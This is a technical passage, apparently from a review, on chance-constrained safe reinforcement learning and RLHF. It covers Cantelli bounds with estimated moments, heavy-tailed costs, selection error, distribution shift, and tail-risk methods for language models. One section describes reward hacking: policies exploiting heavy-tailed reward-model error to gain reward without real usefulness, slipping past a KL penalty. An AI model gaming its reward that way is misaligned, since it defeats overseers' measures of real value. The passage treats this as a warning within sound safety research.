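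| Test episodes N | Adjusted k at ε = 0.01 | Adjusted k at ε = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | none |
| 1,000 | 10.5 | 1,000 |
| 10,000 | 10.0 | 33.3 |
| 100,000 | 9.95 | 31.8 |
| True moments | 9.95 | 31.6 |

The adjustment is small once N reaches about 10/ε, but the method guarantees almost nothing when N is below 1/ε. For ε = 10⁻⁵, the designer needs at least 100,000 episodes, so the dangerous policy would not have passed after 1,000.

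Priore and Oishi (2023), in *Chance Constrained Stochastic Optimal Control Based on Sample Statistics*, prove a one-sided bound of the same type and use it to plan how several satellites can meet without colliding. Their bound is looser, with a factor of 14.5 instead of 10.5 for 1,000 samples and ε = 0.01. They acknowledge that their method is more conservative than other sample-based methods, but found this reasonable in practice. Stellato, Van Parys and Goulart (2017), in *Multivariate Chebyshev Inequality With Estimated Mean and Variance*, extend the two-sided bound to several dimensions, assuming only that the samples are independent and identically distributed.

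The probability in these bounds covers both the random choice of test episodes and the future episode. Priore and Oishi describe their guarantee as holding "almost surely", but a designer who draws an unlucky sample can still approve an unsafe policy. Suppose the catastrophe happens in 2 per cent of episodes, ordinary costs have a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 2, and ε is 0.01. About 1.8 per cent of samples of 200 episodes contain no catastrophe. With such a sample, the adjusted k is 14, so the left-hand side is 38 and the policy passes, although it breaks its limit twice as often as allowed. The bound is still correct, because these samples are rare enough to keep the violation probability, averaged over all samples, within ε.

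### Robust estimators

Some estimators of the mean are less sensitive to extreme values than the ordinary average. The best known, median-of-means, splits the data into blocks, averages each block, and takes the median of those averages, so a single huge value can distort only one block's average.

Lugosi and Mendelson compare the error guarantees of the ordinary average and median-of-means. For n data points with standard deviation s, Chebyshev's inequality bounds the error of the ordinary average by s/√(nδ), except with probability δ. Median-of-means with about 8 ln(1/δ) blocks has a bound of s√(32 ln(1/δ)/n) at the same failure probability. If the designer tolerates a failure probability of one in a million, median-of-means lowers the bound from 1,000 s/√n to 21 s/√n. At δ = 0.01, however, its bound is slightly worse, at 12 s/√n compared with 10 s/√n.

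These estimators are less suitable for safety than they first appear, because they can discard the rare huge values that the designer most needs to know about. Suppose the designer runs the policy with the rare cost of 10,000 for 10,000 episodes, and two of them contain a catastrophe. For δ = 0.01, median-of-means uses 37 blocks, of which at most two contain a catastrophe. The median of the block averages is therefore 10 for the cost and 100 for its square, which gives an estimated variance of zero. The ordinary sample variance would have exposed the danger. The designer would typically need more than 250,000 episodes for most blocks to contain a catastrophe.

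The theorem still holds because its error margin is huge here. The squared cost has a standard deviation of about a million, so the theorem allows an error of about 121,000 in a mean square whose true value is 10,100. A designer who added that margin would use a standard deviation of about 350 for the cost and reject the policy. But calculating the margin requires an upper limit on how much the squared cost varies, and the estimator doesn't provide one.

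Trimmed and truncated estimators have the same problem. *Nonasymptotic Heavy-Tailed Mean Estimation in Smooth Banach Spaces* (2024) describes a trimmed mean as one that removes extreme observations and averages the rest. With truncation, a designer can get a safe upper estimate of the mean square by discarding costs above a threshold B and adding an allowance for their contribution. If the average of C^p is at most M for some p above 2, that contribution is at most M/B^(p−2), but the designer has to know M in advance to set the allowance. For the policy with the rare catastrophe, the average of C³ is about 10⁸, so truncating at 1,000 requires an allowance of 100,000, which is enough to reject the policy.

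*ℓ1-regression with Heavy-tailed Distributions* (2018) lists needing no such prior knowledge as an advantage of median-of-means. The estimate itself doesn't need it, but a safety guarantee also requires an error margin, which does. Robust estimators therefore work best when a designer can bound a higher moment from physical knowledge, such as the greatest possible damage from one crash.

### Bounds that do not need the variance

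Markov's inequality applies to any power of a non-negative cost, so for every p above zero

P(C > ℓ) ≤ E[C^p]/ℓ^p.

With p below 2, this can give a useful bound even when the variance is infinite. *On solutions of the distributional Bellman equation* (Gerstenberg, Neininger and Spiegel, 2022) applies the same argument to reinforcement learning returns, showing that a finite p-th moment makes the tail shrink at least as fast as x^(−p). For the Pareto cost return with a tail index of 1.5 and a limit of 100, the mean alone gives a bound of 3 per cent. The best choice, p ≈ 1.28, lowers this to 1.9 per cent, while the true violation probability is 0.1 per cent. A designer could accept the policy on the basis of this bound if ε = 0.02, but not if ε = 0.01. The designer also needs to know the p-th moment, and estimating it from heavy-tailed data is slow for the same reasons as before.

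When costs cannot be negative, the mean alone can give a tighter bound than Cantelli's inequality, which also uses the variance. *Chebyshev Inequalities for Products of Random Variables* (2016) gives the best one-sided bound for non-negative quantities with a known mean and variance. If the limit ℓ lies between μ and μ + σ²/μ, that bound is μ/ℓ, so knowing the variance does not tighten it. For the policy with the rare catastrophe, this range is 11 to about 918, which includes the limit of 100. The mean alone limits the violation probability to 11 per cent, whereas Cantelli's inequality gives 56 per cent because it also allows for negative costs. If the variance is infinite, the bound is μ/ℓ for every limit above the mean. This bound is rarely tight enough, since ε = 0.01 would require a mean cost of at most one hundredth of the limit.

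### Clipping the cost

A simpler repair is to clip the cost return, replacing every value above a cap with the cap. This guarantees a finite variance. If the cap is at or above the cost limit, clipping doesn't change the probability of reaching the limit, so applying Cantelli's inequality to the clipped return gives a valid bound for the original return.

Clipping works surprisingly well for the Pareto policy with a tail index of 1.5. Clipped at the limit of 100, its cost return has a mean of 2.8 and a standard deviation of 5.4. At ε = 0.01 the left-hand side of the Cantelli surrogate is 56.5, which is below the limit, so the policy passes. The bound on its violation probability is 0.31 per cent, compared with a true value of 0.1 per cent. Raising the cap to 1,000 increases the standard deviation to 10.7 and the left-hand side to about 110, so the policy fails.

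Like SteinGate's capping, clipping hides how severe each violation was. It lowers the CVaR of the Pareto policy at ε = 0.01 from 65 to 45, though the policy's worst episodes are just as bad as before. The Cantelli surrogate normally limits both the violation probability and the CVaR, but after clipping it limits the CVaR only of the clipped cost.

Clipping also removes the agent's incentive to limit damage once an episode reaches the cap, because further harm adds nothing to the clipped cost. For example, if hitting one shelf reaches the cap, a robot that has hit one may learn to drive through the others when that gets it to its goal faster. To keep some incentive, a designer could clip the cost for the chance constraint and separately limit the mean of the unclipped cost, provided that this mean is finite.

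Clipping also does not help with events missing from the sample. If the designer clips the cost of 10,000 to 100, a test using the true mean and variance still correctly rejects the policy at ε = 10⁻⁵, but 90 per cent of 1,000-episode samples still contain only costs of 10.

### How feedback creates power laws

Heavy-tailed costs can come from heavy-tailed inputs, such as insurance claims or market movements. They can also arise when every input is small, if the system sometimes amplifies its own errors.

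Suppose that a controller tries to keep a machine on a set path, and that its error x changes from one step to the next according to

x′ = Ax + 1.

Here A is a random multiplier, redrawn at each step, and the 1 is a new disturbance. On most steps the controller reduces the existing error, so A is below 1, but sometimes it overcorrects and A is above 1. If a run of m overcorrections has probability q^m and multiplies the error by g^m, then an error g times as large is q times as likely, so the probability of a large error follows a power law.

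Harry Kesten proved the general result in 1973. Kevei (2015), in *A note on the Kesten–Grincevičius–Goldie theorem*, gives its modern form for the recursion x′ = Ax + B. The long-run distribution has a power-law tail with an index α that solves

E[A^α] = 1,

provided that A isn't negative, that the average of A^α ln A over values above 1 is finite, and that the average of |B|^α is finite. There are also conditions to exclude special cases. The equation follows from a consistency argument. If P(x > z) is about cz^(−α) for large z, then B hardly matters at that size, and after one step the probability is about cz^(−α) × E[A^α]. For the distribution to stay the same, E[A^α] has to be 1.

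If A is uniform between 0 and b, then E[A^α] = b^α/(α + 1), and we can use this to calculate the tail index for different values of b.

| Largest multiplier b | Average multiplier | Tail index α | Long-run mean and variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.75 | 3.9 | both finite |
| 1.6 | 0.80 | 2.9 | both finite |
| 1.73 | 0.87 | 2 | variance infinite |
| 1.8 | 0.90 | 1.7 | variance infinite |
| 2 | 1.00 | 1 | both infinite |

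With b = 1.8, the mean square error grows by about 8 per cent per step without end, because the average of A² is 1.08. A designer who checked only the average behaviour would miss this, since the controller removes a tenth of the error on average and the long-run mean error is only 10.

The power law requires the system to sometimes amplify errors. *On tails of perpetuities* (Hitczenko, 2011) recounts that if A never exceeds 1, the tail is no heavier than exponential for suitably light disturbances. A heavy-tailed disturbance B can also cause a power law by itself, and the error then has the same tail index as the disturbance.

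The result extends to systems with many interacting variables, where A is a random matrix. *On the empirical spectral distribution of matrix perpetuities* (2026) describes power-law tails as the common theme of the different versions of the theorem, although their exact conditions vary. However, the tail can be irregular rather than a clean power law if the logarithms of the possible multipliers are all whole-number multiples of one value, as with multipliers of 1/2 and 2. *Implicit renewal theory in the arithmetic case* (2016) analyses such cases. A designer who fitted a smooth tail to data from a simulator with these multipliers could get a misleading answer.

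### Discounting, finite episodes and caps

In reinforcement learning, the discounted cost return also follows a recursion. It equals the current cost plus γ times the return from the next step. The multiplier here is the discount factor γ, which is always below 1, so discounting cannot create a power law. Gerstenberg and colleagues show that if every step's cost is at most K, the return is at most K/(1 − γ), which is 100 for K = 1 and γ = 0.99. For any p ≥ 1, if each step's cost has a finite p-th moment, so does the return.

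Discounting doesn't remove a power law already in the step costs. Gerstenberg and colleagues prove that the return keeps the same tail index. In the simplest case, with a single state and independent costs, a very large return is 1/(1 − γ^α) times as likely as an equally large cost at one step. For γ = 0.99 and α = 1.5, this is about 67 times, because an extreme cost at any of many steps can push the total over the limit. Their theory covers systems with finitely many states, but a tracking error that can grow without limit needs infinitely many, so feedback in the environment can still produce heavy-tailed step costs before discounting.

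Errors have a limited number of steps in which to multiply in a finite episode, so in the example with b = 1.8, starting from an error of zero, the variance is finite after any fixed number of steps. But it grows quickly with episode length. After 100 steps, the mean error is 10 and the standard deviation is about 550. After 1,000 steps, the mean is still 10, but the standard deviation is about 6 × 10¹⁷, and nearly all of it comes from runs of overcorrections so rare that no sample would contain one. Cantelli's inequality holds with the true moments, but no designer could estimate them from test episodes.

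A cap on each step's cost, like those in the simulated benchmarks, keeps the variance finite whatever the dynamics, provided that the episode is finite or later costs are discounted. The cap can be physical, for example if a robot's error can't exceed the width of the room. A trading agent that borrows to increase its positions may have no comparable cap on its losses, so its designer should check for an infinite variance before using either mean-variance formula.

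## Whether the bound survives training and deployment

Cantelli's inequality applies to a fixed policy with a known mean and variance. In training, however, the trainer chooses a policy from many candidates using estimates, which favours policies that look safer than they are. After training, the policy may also meet conditions that were absent from its training episodes.

### Selection error

The policy from the earlier example has a catastrophe in 2 per cent of episodes, twice the rate its ε of 0.01 allows. No catastrophe appears in 1.8 per cent of 200-episode tests, so the policy passes them.

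That error rate may be tolerable for a single policy, but it grows quickly if the designer tests many policies of this kind and keeps any that pass.

| Dangerous policies tested | Chance that at least one passes |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8% |
| 10 | 16% |
| 100 | 83% |
| 1,000 | almost certain |

The dangerous policies that pass the test are the ones whose variance it underestimated. Safe policies may pass too, but if the dangerous ones earn more reward by taking shortcuts, a designer who picks the passing policy with the highest reward will pick a dangerous one.

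Selection error can occur without catastrophes. Suppose 100 candidates all have a true left-hand side of 110, above the limit of 100, and each estimate has a standard error of 5. The lowest estimate will on average be 2.5 standard errors too low, at about 97.5, so the candidate that looks best will usually pass, although none should.

Chebyshev bounds for estimated moments assume that the test episodes and the next episode are interchangeable. That assumption fails once the designer has chosen the policy for its good test results, so the bounds are no longer guaranteed to hold.

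A fresh test solves this, because one of the lucky policies above would fail a test of 200 new episodes 98 per cent of the time. The designer can also make the original tests longer. To keep the chance of accepting any dangerous policy below 5 per cent, one candidate needs 149 episodes and 100 candidates need 377 each. The number of episodes grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates, so longer tests are practical for a short list. But training a neural network adjusts many thousands of weights in whatever direction improves the estimates, rather than working through a list.

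Canary trains against the Cantelli surrogate and selects a new policy at each update. The settings that Tangri and Calliess report imply about 800 updates in a run on PointGoal and about 5,000 on EcoAnt. Each PointGoal batch contains 125 steps from each of 20 simulated robots. If that amounts to about 20 episodes, a policy with a violation probability of 1.1 per cent produces no violations in 80 per cent of batches. Canary uses the same batch to estimate the moments, choose the direction of the update and check the predicted constraints for the new policy, so an error in the batch affects all three.

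Two things limit the damage. Canary collects a new batch after every update, so it tests each new policy on data that was not used to choose it. The Cantelli surrogate is also so conservative that a policy that passes only because of estimation error may still satisfy the chance constraint, as Tangri and Calliess point out. For example, if costs are Normal with a mean of 40 and the limit is 100, the true standard deviation could be more than four times the largest value the surrogate allows before 1 per cent of episodes exceeded the limit. There may be no such margin if a policy's cost can take only two values.

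Even before any selection, Canary's estimate makes policies look slightly safer than they are. Tangri and Calliess calculate that it understates the squared form of the constraint by σ²/(εN) on average, where N is the number of episodes. For the policy with a mean of 40 and a standard deviation of 20, the bias is 2,000 at ε = 0.01 and N = 20. That is small next to the 36,000 by which the policy actually exceeds the constraint, but it could make a policy that narrowly violates the constraint appear to satisfy it.

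### What Canary's theorem leaves out

Canary's theorem limits how far one update can overshoot the Cantelli condition, but the limit is proportional to a factor K, which depends on the trust region's size δ and the cost discount factor γ. With δ = 0.01, the value used in the experiments, K grows with γ as follows.

| Discount factor γ | K |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 13 |
| 0.99 | 1,400 |
| 0.999 | 141,000 |
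| 1 (used in the experiments) | infinite |

A smaller trust region can compensate, but keeping K constant while γ rises from 0.9 to 0.99 means shrinking δ by a factor of about 12,000, which would make each update tiny. One term of the bound contains a further factor of 1/(1 − γ), so the full bound loosens even faster than K grows.

The theorem also does not account for errors in the estimated moments and advantages. More data would not fully solve this problem, because the bound depends on the largest expected advantage at any state, including states the agent has never visited.

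The bound on the Cantelli condition doesn't cover the recovery steps that Canary takes when no policy within reach is predicted to meet both constraints. Tangri and Calliess state that no type of update guarantees the chance constraint itself.

### Canary's policies outside the constraint

At ε = 0.02, the Cantelli surrogate requires the mean cost to be at least seven standard deviations below the limit. All 60 training runs on EcoAnt and PointGoal settled on policies that did not meet this requirement. At the median distances of 6.1 and 5.0 standard deviations, the inequality could guarantee only that the violation probabilities were at most 2.6 and 3.8 per cent, even if the mean and variance were known exactly. The policies usually met the 2 per cent target anyway, with average measured violation rates of 0.2 and 1.1 per cent, because their costs were less extreme than the worst case the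 inequality allows for.

Tangri and Calliess say that they chose the limits so that some policy could satisfy both of Canary's constraints. If so, training failed to find such a policy in any of the 60 runs on the two tasks other than IcyLake, even though the agents gave up most of the reward that an unconstrained agent earned. On IcyLake, 22 of the 30 runs settled within the constraint. Across all three tasks, 82 of 90 runs had violation probabilities below 2 per cent.

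These measurements are good evidence about the simulated tasks, but they average over policies that were still changing, so a designer would want to test the final policy separately. If 149 new episodes contain no violations, the designer can be 95 per cent confident that the violation probability is below 2 per cent. A policy with a true rate of 0.2 per cent has about a 74 per cent chance of passing that test. If the true rate is 1.1 per cent, a test that allows some violations would need roughly 1,250 episodes to give the policy an 80 per cent chance of passing. Running either test in a simulator takes little compute and doesn't require Cantelli's inequality.

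### Errors in the cost critic

Selection error also affects individual actions. A critic's predictions can be too high or too low, and an agent that selects actions for low predicted cost will tend to pick those with predictions that are too low. If ten actions all lead to a true future cost of 25, and the critic's errors have a standard deviation of 5, the lowest of the ten predictions will average about 17. The selected action then appears to meet a limit of 20 comfortably, although its true future cost exceeds that limit.

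Disagreement between critics is one warning sign. *BCPPO* (Hou, Chen and Rui, 2026) trains five cost critics from different random starting points, leaving out a random fifth of the data for each critic at every update. The critics' predictions should be similar where training data is plentiful, but they depend more on the starting point and the samples used where it is scarce. The algorithm adds a penalty proportional to the standard deviation of the five predictions, which steers the agent away from actions for which the predictions differ widely.

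To test whether disagreement reveals missing data, Hou and colleagues took 15 trained policies, deleted one region of the training data and retrained the critics. They measured how well disagreement identified the deleted region, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Deleting the region raised the score by 0.17 in one comparison and 0.10 in another, relative to deleting the same amount of data elsewhere. Adding noise to the critics' targets could not explain the rise. Disagreement therefore responds to gaps in the data, although the improvement is modest.

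Agreement is much weaker evidence of safety. The five critics learn from the same targets, which come from one shared network, so an error in that network carries over to all of them. Disagreement also measures uncertainty about the average cost, not variation between episodes. If an action has a one in 1,000 chance of a cost of 1,000 and otherwise costs nothing, all five critics will correctly predict an average cost of 1 given enough data. Their disagreement will then vanish, even though the chance of the large cost hasn't changed.

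Hou and colleagues make the same distinction when they apply Cantelli's inequality to their critics. The inequality bounds the share of critics whose predictions lie far above the group's average, not the share of episodes that exceed a cost limit.

They compared the algorithm with six others on five tasks, in 175 training runs. No other method had both a higher average reward and a lower CVaR on any task. This evidence is limited because each policy had only 20 test episodes, so the worst 5 per cent was a single episode. The disagreement penalty may have contributed little. With the default settings, it equals about 0.2 per cent of the critics' standard deviation, and it has no effect while the multiplier on mean cost is zero. On one task, the multiplier was above zero in only 0.1 per cent of the logged updates. Removing the penalty had mixed effects across three tasks.

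The comparison does give direct evidence against relying on the mean. Of the 175 final policies, 18 had a mean cost within their limit but a CVaR above it.

Training updates can also have heavy tails. Garg and colleagues found in 2021 that the gradients of proximal policy optimization, a widely used training algorithm, were heavy-tailed, and became more so as the policy moved away from the one that had collected the data. They concluded that the algorithm's clipping of large values works mainly by reducing the effect of these tails. Clipping makes training more stable, but for safety costs it has the same drawback as a trimmed mean, because a batch that contains a catastrophe may change the policy no more than an ordinary batch does.

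### When conditions change after training

Even perfect estimates describe only the conditions in which the designer collected the episodes. Suppose a policy has a mean cost of 40 and a standard deviation of 6, so it just passes the Cantelli surrogate at ε = 0.01 with a limit of 100. After deployment, 3 per cent of episodes take place in a new type of building, where costs are around 120, so the violation probability rises to about 3 per cent. Cantelli's inequality still holds for the new distribution, whose standard deviation is about 15, but the designer calculated the surrogate from the old one.

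One remedy is to require the surrogate to hold for a range of moments. If the mean might be as high as μ_max and the standard deviation as high as σ_max, the condition becomes

μ_max + kσ_max ≤ ℓ.

For example, a designer might allow for the mean rising from 40 to 50 and the standard deviation growing by half. At ε = 0.01, the standard deviation measured in training must be at most 3.4 instead of 6.0. The guarantee also covers any mixture of conditions within the range, even if the mixture has a standard deviation above σ_max, because each condition has a violation probability of at most ε and so their average does too.

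The designer has to choose the range, and the training data can't show how far conditions might move outside it. Sometimes it is easier to put an upper bound on how often new conditions will occur. If at most a fraction q of deployed episodes come from unforeseen conditions, and all of those episodes might violate the constraint, the policy needs a violation probability of at most (ε − q)/(1 − q) in familiar conditions. With ε = 0.01 and q = 0.005, Cantelli's k rises from 9.95 to 14.1. If q is above 0.01, no safety margin in familiar conditions can guarantee an overall violation probability of at most ε.

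The conditions can also stay the same while their frequencies change, as when a delivery robot moves to a busier district. If no kind of episode becomes more than four times as common, the violation probability can at most quadruple, so the designer can train with ε/4. For ε = 0.01, this raises the Normal k from 2.33 to 2.81 and Cantelli's k from 9.95 to 20.

The optimiser can also cause a shift by moving to designs or states where a learned model has little data. Petsagkourakis and colleagues keep each step near the data, which protects against these shifts but not against external ones.

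A designer can also keep monitoring costs after deployment. Chemingui and colleagues designed SteinGate for use during training, but it could also serve as a monitor because its comparison with a reference distribution needs only a sample of recent costs. It would still give little warning of a new kind of rare crash.

### Limits on harm in language models

Language models face the same problem in a simpler form, since each episode usually consists of one prompt and one response. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and the trainer adjusts the language model to increase the predicted reward. Safe RLHF, which Dai and colleagues introduced in 2023, trains a reward model on judgments of helpfulness and a cost model on separate judgments of harm. It then maximises average reward while keeping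 average cost at or below zero.

This is a CMDP limit on the mean, with the added weakness that cost scores can be negative, so very low scores can offset harmful responses. If 99 per cent of responses score 10, which counts as harmful, and the rest score −1,000, the average is −0.1 and the model meets the limit.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) addresses selection error with a method called HC-RLHF, which splits the prompts into a training set and a held-out set. The method trains one candidate model, then uses the held-out prompts to calculate an upper confidence bound on that model's mean cost. If the bound is above the threshold, the algorithm returns "No Solution Found" instead of a model. Because the held-out prompts played no part in choosing the candidate, selection can't make its mean cost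 on them look low.

During training, HC-RLHF requires the mean cost plus K standard deviations to stay below the threshold. This has the same form as the mean-variance surrogate, but K measures uncertainty about the mean, so it shrinks as the number of samples grows. With 4,000 held-out prompts and a 10 per cent chance of error, the final test adds 0.02 standard deviations to the sample mean. The Normal surrogate for individual responses would add 2.33 at ε = 0.01, and Cantelli's would add 9.95. A model with a mean cost of −0.3 and a standard deviation of 10 would therefore pass at a threshold of zero, even though nearly half of its responses would count as harmful if its costs were Normal.

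The guarantee rests on several assumptions:

- The average cost over the held-out prompts must be approximately Normal, which is reasonable for large samples unless costs have heavy tails. If costs are bounded, Hoeffding's inequality can replace this assumption.
- The cost model's scores must be a fair measure of harm, because the proof concerns the mean score.
- Prompts after deployment must come from the same distribution. Chittepu and colleagues warn that users may rephrase harmful requests to avoid detection.

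The designer must also use the held-out set only once, because changing the settings and retesting after a failure gives unsafe models more chances to pass. If ten unsafe models each had an independent 10 per cent chance of passing, the chance that at least one passed would be 65 per cent.

In 30 trials with a small model, HC-RLHF never returned an unsafe model. Thirty successes are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 9.5 per cent, just under the promised limit of 10 per cent. Every candidate passed the held-out test, so the trials didn't show whether the test would reject an unsafe one. In a separate comparison with stricter thresholds, HC-RLHF met all five and Safe RLHF missed the two strictest, in a single run of each.

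### Constraining the tail of harm

More recent methods include the tail in the training objective. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) trains with CVaR and describes a 2024 method that maximises the average reward over the worst fraction of responses. Such objectives do not limit how often a response may be harmful.

*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) compares the full distribution of a model's costs with that of a reference model, usually the model before reinforcement learning. The aim is stochastic dominance, where every quantile of the new model's cost is at or below the same quantile for the reference. The paper's method, RAD, adds up the gaps at the quantiles where the new model is better and requires the total to reach a set amount. A designer can give more weight to the high quantiles, for example by counting only those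 that enter CVaR.

The constraint ignores quantiles where the new model is worse. The paper's experiments required an improvement of 10. With equal weights, a model could achieve this by lowering the cost of its best 95 per cent of responses by 11 each, even if the worst 5 per cent became far more harmful. The paper's guarantee of lower risk therefore holds only if the gaps where the new model is worse vanish. According to the paper, these gaps typically approach zero as training converges, but the constraint doesn't enforce this.

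They tested several weightings on a three-billion-parameter model. The table gives the share of responses that the cost model rated as safe, along with results on HarmBench, a set of adversarial prompts not used in training. On HarmBench, another language model judged which of two responses was less harmful.

| Model | Rated safe | HarmBench wins against Safe RLHF | HarmBench losses |
|---|---|---|---|
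| Reference model | 55% | 12% | 68% |
| Safe RLHF | 93% | – | – |
| RAD, equal weights | 92% | 38% | 40% |
| RAD, VaR weights | 88% | 40% | 32% |
| RAD, CVaR weights | 97% | 29% | 25% |
| RAD, exponential weights | 96% | 28% | 20% |

With CVaR weights, the share of unsafe responses fell from 7 to 3 per cent, which would meet a chance constraint at ε = 0.05. Equal weights gave no improvement over Safe RLHF, so emphasizing the tail seems to matter more than comparing whole distributions.

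The 97 per cent figure comes from the same cost model that guided training, so it is prone to selection error. Training favours responses that this model scores as safe, including any that it scores incorrectly. On HarmBench, with a different judge and unfamiliar prompts, the CVaR version led by only four percentage points, less than the variation between training runs. It is unclear whether the different judge or the unfamiliar prompts reduced the lead.

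### Heavy-tailed errors in the reward

RLHF usually includes a penalty on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the new model and the original, meant to stop the new model from drifting into strange outputs that the reward model overrates. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that the penalty's success depends on the tail of the reward model's error. If the error is light-tailed, loosening the penalty lets the best policies achieve ever higher true value. If it is heavy-tailed, some policies get arbitrarily high reward while being no more useful than the original model.

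Suppose that the error exceeds x with probability x^(−2) under the original model, so that an error above one million has a probability of one in a trillion. A new model that produces such errors once in 1,000 responses, and otherwise behaves like the original, gains at least 1,000 in average reward, but its KL divergence from the original is only about 0.02. If the error instead had an exponential tail with a mean of 1, any model that gained 1,000 this way would have a KL divergence of at least 990, and the KL penalty would prevent it.

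The KL divergence is an average, so it puts little weight on large changes in the probability of rare outputs. Canary's trust region has the same weakness. At a single state, a limit of 0.01 allows an action's probability to rise from one in a trillion to about one in 2,000, if the network can represent such a change. An agent with this probability of taking the action at each of 1,000 steps would take it at least once in 39 per cent of episodes.

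Kwa and colleagues also searched for extreme outputs from existing reward models and found tails consistent with light-tailed error, so their result is a warning about future reward signals rather than evidence that current ones fail this way. The same reasoning applies to a cost model, where a few outputs with hugely underestimated costs could bring the estimated mean within its limit.

### Forecasting rare harmful outputs

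A developer may test a language model on a few thousand prompts and then deploy it to answer billions. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) uses extreme value theory to forecast risks in deployment from the smaller test. For each test prompt, it estimates the probability that the model produces a given harmful behaviour. Most of these probabilities may be tiny, but the distribution of the highest ones indicates how much higher the maximum will be among many more prompts.

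Estimating the probability of a harmful response to each prompt gives more information than counting failures. If none of 1,000 prompts leads to a harmful response, the estimates can still distinguish a model whose highest probability is one in 100,000 from one whose highest is one in 100 million, which a count can't do.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) makes a similar forecast. If a fraction p of prompts have a risk above some level, the chance that n independent prompts include at least one of them is 1 − (1 − p)^n. If p is one in 10,000, the chance is about 10 per cent for 1,000 prompts and almost 100 per cent for 100,000. The study used 309 queries with 25 paraphrases of each, estimated the risks on 30 per cent of these prompts and predicted the highest risks among the rest. The forecasts were reliable at several levels of harm.

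This was a fairly easy test. The prompts standing in for deployment outnumbered the test prompts by only 2.3 to 1, whereas in a real deployment the ratio might be a million to one. If paraphrases of the same query fell on both sides of the split, the stand-in prompts were also more similar to the test prompts than real deployment prompts would be.

Both forecasts assume that future prompts resemble the test prompts and that the test set reaches far enough into the tail. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* suggests drawing test prompts from past usage or a small trial release, and updating the forecast as real prompts arrive. Developers can instead search for prompts that cause the behaviour, but a search can find failures too rare ever to occur in use and can miss others because it doesn't try the prompts that cause them. A forecast also applies only to the model the developer tested.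 If the developer fine-tunes the model until its forecast looks acceptable, selection error returns, and the new model needs new test prompts.

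## What caution costs in performance

Every surrogate that guarantees the chance constraint also rejects some policies that satisfy it. The agent loses reward if the surrogate rejects the best policy that satisfies the chance constraint. In published experiments, the loss ranges from a fraction of one per cent to nearly all of the reward. Those experiments also show that the stricter constraint does not always make the policy safe.

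### How the constraints nest

Tangri and Calliess describe the conditions as nested sets. Policies that satisfy the Cantelli surrogate also satisfy the CVaR constraint, and policies that satisfy the CVaR constraint also satisfy the chance constraint. The Normal surrogate does not fit into this chain, because a policy can satisfy it and still violate the chance constraint.

The table shows the largest standard deviation each condition allows when the mean cost is 40, the limit is 100 and ε = 0.01.

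| Shape of the cost return | Chance constraint | CVaR constraint | Cantelli surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 25.8 | 22.5 | 6.0 |
| Student t, 3 degrees of freedom | 22.9 | 14.8 | 6.0 |
| Shifted exponential | 16.6 | 13.0 | 6.0 |

The policy in the running example has a cost standard deviation of 20. If its costs are Normal, it satisfies both the chance and CVaR constraints. If they follow a Student t distribution, it satisfies only the chance constraint, and if they are exponential, it satisfies neither. It fails the Cantelli surrogate in all three cases. If the policy had just two possible costs, with the higher one occurring in slightly more than one episode in 100, the two constraints and the surrogate would all allow a standard deviation of up to about 6.

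These gaps do not determine how much reward the agent loses, because the rejected policies may be no better than the accepted ones. In the power-grid test by Lu and Yi, using the expected-cost surrogate reduced the reward by only about 0.2 per cent. With fewer samples, Lu and Yi's own method, which uses the exact constraint, chose a policy that earned about 0.3 per cent less than the best one. More data removes this loss but not the surrogate's, and certifying a policy twice as close to its violation threshold takes about four times as many samples.

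### A request for 90 per cent that produced 99

Peng, Mu and colleagues reported a much larger loss in *Model-Based Actor-Critic with Chance Constraint for Stochastic System* (2021). They trained a simulated car to follow another car quickly and closely while keeping a gap of more than two metres for 80 steps with a target probability. One method used Boole's inequality and limited the expected number of unsafe steps. Their own method simulated 8,192 runs per update and penalised unsafe steps only while the measured probability of staying safe was below the target.

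| Method | Target of 90%: safe runs | Reward | Target of 99.9%: safe runs | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 90.28% | 50.2 | 99.88% | 44.0 |
| Boole's inequality | 99.72% | 31.8 | 99.43% | 29.9 |

At the 90 per cent target, the conservative method was far safer than required and earned 37 per cent less reward than the direct method. Peng and colleagues attribute this loss to the bound, but their second test suggests that the bound explains only part of it. With its target raised to 99.9 per cent, the direct method became safer than the conservative method was in either test, and its reward fell by only 6 points. The other 12 points of the original gap are probably due to weaker learning by the conservative method, which learned by trial and error, while the direct method could use a model of the cars' motion.

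The conservative method lost reward and still missed the stricter target. Its violation probability was 0.57 per cent, almost six times the 0.1 per cent allowed. Boole's inequality is always valid, so training must have failed to satisfy the surrogate constraint.

### Standard methods on navigation tasks

The most detailed evidence on this dispute comes from an October 2026 study by Tetteh and Fleming of Iowa State University. They first tested five standard algorithms, all of which limit the mean cost, on three Safety-Gymnasium navigation tasks. Episodes lasted up to 1,000 steps, and the cost limit was 25. They ran each trained policy for 100 episodes, each with a new layout, and averaged the ten highest costs.

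| Task | Algorithm | Training runs | Reward | Mean cost | Average cost of worst tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | SAC-Lagrangian | 3 | 25.4 | 48 | 116 |
| | TRPO-Lagrangian | 3 | 25.7 | 47 | 110 |
| | FOCOPS | 3 | 25.4 | 52 | 134 |
| | PPO-Lagrangian | 4 | 10.2 | 55 | 229 |
| | CPO | 3 | 2.9 | 19 | 139 |
| PointGoal2 | TRPO-Lagrangian | 3 | 7.9 | 87 | 350 |
| | SAC-Lagrangian | 1 | 0.0 | 51 | 455 |
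| PointButton1 | FOCOPS | 3 | 11.1 | 86 | 246 |
| | TRPO-Lagrangian | 2 | 5.2 | 79 | 353 |

In the worst tenth of episodes, cost was between 4.4 and 18.2 times the limit. Only CPO kept its mean cost below the limit of 25, so the other policies were not safe on average either. CPO is therefore the clearest example of a policy that meets the limit on average but still has dangerous episodes. Its worst tenth of episodes accounted for nearly three quarters of its mean cost.

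### Stricter constraints on the same tasks

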